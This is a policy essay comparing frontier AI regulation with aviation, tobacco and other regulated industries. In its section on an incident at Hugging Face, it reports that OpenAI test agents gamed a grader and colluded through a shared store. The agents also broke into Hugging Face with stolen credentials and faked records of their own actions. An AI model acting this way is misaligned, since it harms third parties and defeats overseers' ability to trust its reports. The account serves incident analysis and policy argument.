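On 10 June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and said governments should model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws such as SB 53, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. Amodei thought the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model, had made that form clear. He added that future systems might resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the letter that took two Anthropic models off the market.

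The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer has over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted results, get access to the most capable models and publish its own opinion. A government agency could then block or deter dangerous releases.

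| Step | Airliner | Frontier model under Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a prototype | Experimental certificate, with test flights away from towns | No permission needed, but six-monthly risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale |
| Approving the design | Type certificate before airlines can carry passengers | The developer's tests and an outside review, with the agency able to act on listed violations |
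| Pass mark | No catastrophic single failure, and about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | No "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without a number |
| Checking each copy | Production and airworthiness certificates | None |
| Operators | Certificates for airlines and licences for pilots | None |
| Changes to the product | FAA approval of major changes | A new public report if the model is materially more capable or has weaker safeguards |
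| Accidents | Immediate notice, then an independent investigation | A report within 15 days |
| Stopping use | The FAA can ground the type | Restrictions on models already in use, in extreme cases |

Some of the gaps don't matter. Copies of a model are identical, so checking each one would be pointless. Licensing every user of a chatbot would be absurd, although licensing users might be reasonable for a version without safeguards against hacking.

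The lack of a type certificate matters more. Amodei wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", but Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of ways to do this and says they could start with a lighter one. Under the mechanism it describes, the agency reviews reports from the developer and evaluators for violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that the models "as deployed" are too dangerous. It can then fine the developer or forbid further releases until the developer corrects the problem. A new model could therefore reach customers before the agency had judged it, so the agency's power would be closer to recall than to certification.

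One of Anthropic's optional safeguards would also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. The FAA can refuse a certificate because its engineers aren't convinced, but this agency couldn't act on a risk that the evaluator missed. The limit is meant to prevent political favouritism, a concern that the June episode made look quite reasonable.

Anthropic's proposal is still stronger than OpenAI's from eight days earlier, in which the outside evaluator can't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It also addresses a problem seen with the MAX, where the Boeing unit doing the checks lacked this kind of independence from the company. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that the industry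 pay them through a common fund.

### No agreed failure rate

Aircraft certification depends on a shared idea of what counts as safe enough. The same arithmetic could be applied to AI. If the public would tolerate one catastrophe, as SB 53 defines it, every 100 years, and ten covered models were in use at any time, each model's allowance would be one in 1,000 per year. Dividing that equally among Anthropic's four risks would give one in 4,000 per year for each risk.

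Nobody could show that a model met this limit. Engineers know how often a pump fails because thousands of pumps have run for millions of hours, and they can multiply the probabilities for two pumps because the pumps fail independently. But an attacker deliberately looks for weak points, and a trick that gets past the safeguards on one copy of a model usually works on all of them. Two safeguards can also fail together if the same trick gets past both.

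The lack of a pass mark mattered in June 2026, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5's weaknesses justified stopping it. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported that by late June the two sides were discussing a common method for judging such weaknesses.

The parts of aviation safety that work without numbers are probably easier to apply to AI. A regulator could require particular safeguards, as the FAA does for evacuation equipment, or forbid any arrangement in which one failure leads to catastrophe. Ball said aviation relies on checkable statements, and compliance with rules like these can be checked. For example, an inspector can establish whether the computers running a dangerous test have any route to the internet. The FAA's approach to software is harder to apply because it requires the developer to write down what the software should do and verify the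 design against that, and nobody designs the inside of a trained model this way.

### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the agency that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, since Amodei doesn't propose to license users. Sacks also warned that an agency would handicap the United States against China, because China would not adopt the same rules. He thinks Amodei's approach would leave frontier AI in too few hands.

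In June, Sacks put the American lead over China in AI at only six to nine months (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40% less. Sacks said that America was "tying itself in knots" with data centre bans and calls for approval before release (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)).

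In reply, Kahn pointed out that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content. The labelling example is weak because labelling doesn't slow a model's development much. His better example is that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that regulation was the reason. Kimi K3 caught up with American models when the United States had no law requiring approval, which supports his view.

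Sacks's argument is mainly about the future, though, where the length of the queue matters most. If every review took 30 days, American releases would come a month later than otherwise, but the lead would shrink by a month only once, because a developer can train its next model during the review. The delay would grow if the agency took longer to review models than developers took to make them.

Aircraft certification partly supports Sacks. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7, a variant of an aircraft that airlines had flown for half a century, after "almost a decade of extensive review". Problems that Boeing created took up much of that time, but an AI agency with delays half as long would be useless. Refusing to create an agency doesn't guarantee speed either. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues, as Ball does, that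 the administration's testing is voluntary in name only, so developers may already be waiting for approval.

Chinese AI models pose a harder problem for the comparison with aircraft. The FAA can keep a foreign airliner out of American airlines' fleets until it has approved the design, but no agency could keep Americans from using a Chinese model whose weights are already online.

### Investigators who don't regulate

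If the regulator that approved an aircraft also investigated its crash, it might have to blame itself. In 1975, Congress therefore made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA. The NTSB finds the probable cause of a crash and makes recommendations, but it doesn't write rules or issue fines. The department must respond to the recommendations within 90 days, although it can reject them. Courts can't admit the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies and crews less reason to hide information.

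Accidents are too rare to reveal every hazard, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and nearly hit the mountain, but only United's pilots had heard about it. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to a system funded by the FAA and run by NASA, which removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days is usually not penalised for it.

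No law creates an equivalent of either institution for AI accidents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of how well a voluntary substitute works.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs events from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

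OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone but all fetched software from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there by writing them as folder names. About 1,200 agents joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

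Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They could have submitted these for full marks, because OpenAI didn't check how an agent had got its flag. Their reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their records and fail them for cheating, so they started looking for ways to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked, and got in with stolen credentials and malicious datasets. Some agents also practised faking records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small-scale fakes.

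OpenAI had already had a warning. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the software store, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness, installed a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. The message board appeared the next day. As with the MAX after the Lion Air crash, the people in charge knew of a serious fault and went ahead with an inadequate fix. The store also gave the agents a way to communicate and a way onto the internet, which is the kind of shared weak point that aircraft engineers have to look for.

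Agents running on one research model did about 95% of the work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so approval before release would not have covered it. At the equivalent stage for aircraft, regulators control test flights. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to secure their internal models but not to get permission to test them.

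Anthropic's plan defines loss of control as narrowly as SB 53 does, so it might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in either. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) lists "loss of control" as an incident whether or not anyone is hurt.

### What METR could see, and what the NTSB could have demanded

METR worked on OpenAI's terms, which it set out in unusual detail.

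| | METR at OpenAI | The NTSB after an air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the investigation | OpenAI invited METR | The law gives the NTSB the job |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, covering dates that OpenAI set | The board decides |
| Time | Six days on site | As long as it needs, often a year or more |
| Records | About 1,300 agent records that OpenAI selected or searched out | Any relevant record, by subpoena if necessary |
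| Witnesses | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | Testimony under oath |
| The thing that failed | No access to the main model | Custody of the wreckage and the right to test it |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The board publishes its own findings, with some protection for trade secrets |

The limits on scope mattered most. METR examined events only up to 13 July, so it didn't look at how agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. It also couldn't assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. An accident investigator would start with questions like these. The NTSB could also have asked who approved the restart on 7 July, and on what evidence.

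METR had too many records to read in six days, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on that model had carried out about 5% of the attack. METR found that the model's analysis was often uncritically biased towards the agents, and couldn't rule out that it was deliberately deceptive. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. After an air crash, the airline has to preserve the wreckage for investigators.

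A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call it independent and asked for "NTSB-level access", if necessary by law. This is a little harsh. METR took no fee, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI invited the team back twice when it found gaps in the data, and METR said the report noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to its conclusions. The NTSB took 17 months to investigate the missing bolts, while METR's 91-page analysis came out about six weeks after the attack, on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)).

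METR acknowledged that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An accident investigator shouldn't have to make that concession. OpenAI could also have cut off METR's access. The NTSB depends on companies' expertise too, and manufacturers routinely help it establish the facts. But when Boeing shared details of the missing-bolts investigation with reporters in 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to its information.

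A statute could give an investigator of AI incidents the NTSB's legal protection as well as its powers. California is suing OpenAI over the break-in, and nothing obvious stops the state from using METR's findings, so the next developer's lawyers may well advise against letting outside investigators in. Developers could not refuse an investigator with compulsory powers, and a rule keeping its conclusions out of damages suits would make employees more willing to talk.

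The other gap is in the reporting of near misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and wants developers to log them systematically and investigate the worst. The state whistleblower laws protect employees who accuse their company, but they don't help an engineer who misconfigured a test environment, noticed in time and wants other companies to avoid the same mistake. NASA's reporting system for pilots was built to collect reports of that kind.

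## Cigarettes: how a lethal product avoided regulation

Food, medicines and aircraft got their regulators after scandals or accidents that killed far fewer people than cigarettes do. Smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans every day, according to a statement that a court ordered the cigarette companies to publish (*United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016). Worldwide, tobacco causes more than 8 million deaths a year (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, 2023). Yet until 2009 no American agency had the power to regulate what went into a cigarette. The companies worked hard to prevent such regulation, and lawsuits later forced them to hand over documents that show how.

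### The Plaza Hotel, December 1953

In mid-December 1953, after two new studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The rivals had previously met only at dinners in honour of some industry leader, according to a memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994). Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, organized the meeting to plan a response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

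The firm's memo of the meeting says the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". Nine days later its staff described the link to cancer as "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nothing could "stop people from being interested in their health". PBS's *A Council of War* quotes both memos.

John Hill, who ran Hill & Knowlton, thought that denying the link would look self-interested. He advised the companies to call for more research and publicize a major scientific controversy, so that people would think the question was still open (TobaccoTactics, *Hill & Knowlton*). The companies followed this plan for the next four decades.

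### The "Frank Statement" and the research committee

On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. The companies accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to fund research through a new joint committee, with a scientific director of "unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

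Part of this was defensible in 1954. Even the judge who later ruled against the companies found that scientists did not reach a consensus on smoking until 1964 (Kessler (2006), headings in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*). But the companies' staff were already more worried than the advertisement implied. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Newspaper readers in 1954 could not have distinguished honest doubt from the doubt that the companies had paid a public relations firm to spread.

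Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from a similar body that the sugar industry had set up in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The committee funded real scientists, many of whom did respectable work on cancer in general. Funding them kept the controversy going but did little to test the companies' claims.

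Alexander Spears, a research executive at the cigarette maker Lorillard, admitted in a 1974 memo that the industry had chosen its joint research for purposes such as public relations, politics and lawsuits, rather than for specific scientific goals. Some of the research money went through "special projects" and special accounts that lawyers helped to run, partly to find and prepare friendly expert witnesses. The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the whole strategy depended on giving academics a financial tie to the industry.

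### Doubt as a product

After the US government concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, cigarette companies kept asking for more research. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, told its president that the industry had used a single "holding strategy" for nearly 20 years. SourceWatch reproduces a passage from the court's opinion in which he describes it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

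The tobacco companies' demand for more research was dishonest because no result would have satisfied them. Such requests are often reasonable, so when an industry says the evidence is too thin for rules, it is useful to ask what evidence would be enough and whether the industry is helping to produce it.

### Front groups and "sand in the gears"

The tobacco industry also had allies whose ties to it were less obvious than the Tobacco Institute's. In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published reports on tobacco advertising bans under the name of a business professor, J. J. Boddewyn. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* shows from company files that the company wrote them, and that neither report disclosed Boddewyn's ties to the industry. Philip Morris staff requested $6,000 for him to write another report, to refute claims that Marlboro's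 marketing targeted children. In 1993 Philip Morris paid a public relations firm to set up the National Smokers Alliance, which presented itself as a grassroots movement.

The companies also slowed down regulators directly. Around 1990, while the Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the risks of second-hand smoke, Philip Morris used political and administrative tactics that it called "sand in the gears". With help from Congressman Thomas Bliley, it delayed the assessment by two and a half years (Landman and Glantz, 2009). This case meets Carpenter and Moss's test for corrosive capture better than almost any other in the record, because it includes a plan, an action and a measurable delay.

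### Weak promises and weak laws

A 1989 planning document prepared for a major British tobacco company shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on labels and advertising didn't work. They promoted these agreements anyway to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. After one agreement in Britain, researchers found that children were still seeing a lot of tobacco marketing.

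In the United States the tobacco industry's biggest problem was local government. City councils passed smoking bans that state legislatures would not, partly because the campaigners were the councillors' neighbours. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could not win locally, so its first priority was to move decisions to the state or federal level. Tina Walls of Philip Morris said in 1994 that the company wanted preemption of local laws in all 50 states. The usual method was to support a state law that mildly restricted smoking and barred towns from going further.

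Over 31 states had some form of law preempting local tobacco rules at the peak in the 1990s, and 23 still did in March 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* compared states at the end of 2001 and found that those with preemption laws had fewer local smoking rules and less protection for indoor workers. The states that passed these laws may already have been friendlier to tobacco, which would explain part of the difference.

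*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* notes that preemption can also guarantee everyone a minimum level of protection, but the laws the tobacco industry backed set a maximum. The same distinction matters in judging a federal AI law that would override the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### How the papers came out

For 40 years outsiders had to guess at most of this. In 1994 a former paralegal, Merrell Williams, leaked some 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers. In one, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In April 1994, before the leak, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Researchers published the first study of the papers in 1995.

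Minnesota sued in 1994 and forced the tobacco companies to hand over millions of pages of documents. In November 1998 the companies settled with 46 other states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to put their documents online. The settlement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and a third research body, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

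The federal government sued the tobacco companies in September 1999 under a racketeering law written for organized crime. The Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that, before the trial, the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because 11 senior executives had broken an order to preserve documents. On 17 August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler made more than 4,000 findings of fact and concluded that the government had proved by "overwhelming evidence" that the companies ran an illegal racketeering enterprise. She found fraud in most of the areas the government had alleged.

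The companies had argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement were sincere and had been kept. They said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

The punishment was mild. The government wanted the companies to give up $280 billion in past profits, but the appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only orders to prevent future violations. Kessler therefore ordered the companies to publish corrections. These first appeared on television and in major newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

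Someone who accused the tobacco companies of a conspiracy in 1960 would have been right but would have failed Carpenter and Moss's test, because the documents that proved intent were still secret. Researchers who now look for tobacco's methods among AI companies mostly lack such documents, and their absence doesn't show whether the companies use those methods. Lawmakers didn't need the tobacco documents to act, because the evidence that cigarettes killed people was public by 1964 and would have justified strict rules even if every tobacco executive had been sincere.

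### From the 1964 report to the 2009 Act

On 11 January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, concluded that smoking was a serious enough hazard to warrant "appropriate remedial action". *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* notes that another expert group had already called cigarettes an important health hazard in 1957.

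The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, responded within months with a planned rule that would have made companies say on packs and in advertisements that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer. Congress replaced it with a weaker law, the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required only the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and only on packs. The law's preemption clause barred any other required health statement on packs and, until mid-1969, also barred the FTC and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements.

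The warning also helped the companies in court. Congress rewrote the clause in a law signed in 1970, which also ended cigarette advertising on television and radio. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the new wording stopped smokers from suing companies for not putting stronger warnings in later advertisements.

Congress also left tobacco out of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes by treating nicotine as a drug and the cigarette as a device for delivering it. The tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that cigarettes were so unsafe that the FDA's own statute would require the agency to ban them. Because Congress had passed several laws on the assumption that cigarettes would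 stay on sale, the majority concluded that it could not have meant to give the FDA the power to regulate them.

In 2002 the FDA stopped a company from selling water containing nicotine because it was an unapproved drug, while cigarettes remained on sale without any approval.

Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed in June 2009. Philip Morris supported the act, unlike its main rivals.

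| Tool | Cigarettes in 1995 | Cigarettes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | None | Required for new products, but not for those on sale in February 2007 |
| Standards for the product | None | The FDA can set limits, but can't ban all cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero |
| Factory inspection | None by a safety regulator | The FDA, every two years by law |
| Recall | None | The FDA, but only for defects that tobacco products don't ordinarily have |
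| Liability | No smoker had ever collected damages | Smokers sue and sometimes win |

This history makes tobacco an awkward example of a "heavily regulated" industry. In 1995 a sandwich shop faced more safety rules than the maker of Marlboro, so the slogan that AI is less regulated than a sandwich shop would have been true of cigarettes. Anyone who says AI should be regulated like tobacco therefore needs to say which period's rules they mean.

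Smoking declined even without product regulation. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and the share had roughly halved by 2009, thanks to taxes, limits on advertising, smoke-free laws and better information. But these measures worked slowly, and more than 20 million Americans died from smoking in the half-century after the 1964 Surgeon General's report.

### What the FDA requires now

A company that wants to sell a new tobacco or nicotine product must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This standard differs from the one for medicines because no cigarette could pass a safety test. The FDA instead weighs the benefit to smokers who switch against the risk that young people will start.

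In August 2026 the FDA authorized three products in the Juul2 e-cigarette system, bringing the number of authorized e-cigarette products to 48, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). After six weeks, between 28% and 49% of the people using the menthol pod had stopped smoking completely. In May the FDA had authorized the first flavours other than tobacco and menthol, for a device that works only near a phone whose owner has proved their age with an official identity document. The company must report on its efforts to keep young people from using the products, and the FDA can withdraw the authorization if their use rises notably (FDA, 2026).

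Companies need separate permission to claim that a product is less harmful. Congress had good reason for this rule, because the industry had spent decades selling "light" cigarettes that were no safer than others. In July the FDA allowed such a claim for 20 ZYN nicotine pouches (Weaver 2026, *FDA authorizes 20 ZYN nicotine pouches*).

Because old products are exempt, a cigarette brand that was on sale in February 2007 needs no authorization, while an e-cigarette that exposes smokers to fewer harmful chemicals does. Legislators who required approval for frontier models would also have to decide how to treat models already on sale. Exempting them would probably do less harm than exempting old cigarettes did, since newer AI models are usually more dangerous than older ones.

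Even the rule for new products is weaker in practice than on paper. Unauthorized e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches remain illegal, but under guidance issued in May 2026, the FDA generally won't prioritize enforcement against a product if it has accepted and filed the company's application (National Law Review, *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance*, 2026). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass* (2026) calls this "a gift to Big Tobacco". A defender could reply that the FDA has limited staff and should go after companies that never applied. In September the FDA (2026) said it was reviewing its experience with the authorization rule, which a lawsuit in Texas is challenging.

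### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005, and more than 180 countries have joined it. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008, member countries adopted guidelines based on the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. The guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to hold such meetings in public where possible, and to refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

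Countries that have joined don't always follow the guidelines. A British parliamentary committee took evidence from tobacco companies for its inquiry into e-cigarettes. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* quotes one participant who said it was wrong to "cancel" evidence because of its source, and that committees should listen while remembering who was speaking. This is a fair principle for most industries, but Article 5.3 exists because tobacco companies abused it for decades.

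AI policy could not easily copy the whole rule. Most people who use a frontier model benefit from it, so the conflict of interest isn't irreconcilable, and officials need developers' help to understand the models. But a regulator's need for expertise can be a weakness. In the 1960s and 1970s the US National Cancer Institute worked on a less hazardous cigarette and invited tobacco companies, which knew more about cigarettes than it did, onto its planning committee. Kessler later included the committee in her account of how the racketeering enterprise operated. AI regulators could adopt the less drastic parts of the guidelines, such as publishing records of meetings with developers and refusing to accept a voluntary agreement in place of a law.

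## Delay, resources and tolerated risk across the industries

In the United States, food, medicines, aircraft and cigarettes are each subject to most of the seven regulatory tools in some form. Frontier AI is routinely subject to two, incident reporting and liability, and California is the only state so far that requires incident reporting.

| Tool | Food | Medicines | Aircraft | Cigarettes | Frontier AI, United States | Frontier AI, EU |
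|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Some new additives | Yes | Yes | New products only | No | No |
| Certification | Kitchens and their managers | Factories must meet manufacturing standards | Design, factory, aircraft, airline and pilot | No | No | No |
| Inspection | Daily in meat plants, less often elsewhere | Factories and trial sites | Factories and airlines | Factories, every two years | Only if the developer agrees | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
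| Incident reporting | Factories, within 24 hours | Suspected side effects | Immediately after a crash | Newly authorized products | California, with New York and Illinois from January | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Independent investigation | Disease-control officials trace outbreaks | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Power to stop or recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Export controls, on uncertain legal grounds | Yes, in serious cases |
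| Liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

American rules for frontier AI look most like the rules for cigarettes in 1995, before the FDA had any power over cigarettes. The EU's rules are closer to those for food factories, where the company writes the safety plan and officials can check it.

### How long the rules took

The next table shows the number of years until the first broad federal law that controlled a product's safety rather than its label. Some of the starting dates are approximate.

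| Industry | Mass sale | Recognized mass harm | Federal safety law | Years from mass sale | Years from harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | About 1880 | 1898 | 1906 | 26 | 8 |
| Medicines | About 1860 | 1937 | 1938 | 78 | 1 |
| Aircraft | Mid-1920s | None before the law | 1926 | About 0 | Not applicable |
| Cigarettes | 1884 | 1964 | 2009 | 125 | 45 |
| Frontier AI | November 2022 | None on this scale | None | 4 so far | Not applicable |

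For meat, the starting point is the refrigerated railway cars that let Chicago's packers sell fresh beef across the country, and the harm is dated from the sickness that soldiers blamed on army beef in the war of 1898. For medicines, the starting point is the patent remedies that companies were advertising nationwide by about 1860. If the harm from medicines is dated from 1905, when Collier's magazine exposed those remedies, the delay is 33 years rather than one year.

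Four years without a federal law is short by these standards. Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* gives other examples. Doctors identified black lung in the mid-19th century, but the federal government didn't regulate coal dust until 1969. Five years passed between the stock market crash of 1929 and the creation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

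Counting in years probably makes the delay in regulating AI look shorter than it is, because AI has changed faster than meatpacking did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and in four years AI went from a chatbot that wrote passable essays to agents that broke into a company's systems. A meat plant in 1906 was still recognizably the same business as in 1880.

Medicines and cigarettes both got a labelling law before a safety law. The safety law came 32 years later for medicines and 44 years later for cigarettes. The state AI laws mostly require disclosure, so they resemble the labelling laws, and safety laws may not follow quickly.

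Aircraft are the exception, because Congress passed the Air Commerce Act when airlines had hardly any passengers. The aviation industry had lobbied for the Act because it believed aircraft needed federal safety rules to reach their commercial potential. So early rules are possible, and these didn't stop air travel from growing. But the Act came 23 years after the first powered flight, when engineers already had a fair idea of why aircraft crashed.

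### Budgets and staff

The figures below for the older regulators are rounded and date from 2024 to 2026. Most of the FAA's roughly 45,000 employees run air traffic control, so the table's FAA figures cover only its aviation safety office.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | About $7 billion | About 19,000 before layoffs in 2025 |
| FAA aviation safety office | About $1.8 billion | More than 7,000 |
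| Food Safety and Inspection Service (meat and poultry) | About $1.2 billion | About 8,000 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Just under $1 billion | About 2,800 |
| CAISI | $10 million | Enough money for fewer than 30 experts |
| AISI | About $80 million | About 100 |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | 145, including 34 in compliance and 38 in AI safety |

The totals exaggerate the gap, because the FDA oversees many thousands of companies, while Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a fairer comparison. It oversees 94 power reactors and spends roughly $10 million per reactor, although some of that goes on nuclear materials and waste. CAISI has about $10 million for all of frontier AI.

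A letter from members of Congress, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates about $15 million by including a loan from a government technology fund. *NIST Budget Update* also reports a request for $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut more than $100 million from the laboratories of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

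The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, such as building tests, running them on new models and briefing other agencies. A minimal version would cost $26 million, and the 2027 request would cover little more than that. The think tank also estimates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure looks too high. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies an equivalent American figure closer to $300 million.

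CAISI also has problems that money wouldn't solve. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reports that officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer tie could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

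The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money but no more legal power. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has roughly 100 employees, while AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a small team can learn a lot when developers cooperate.

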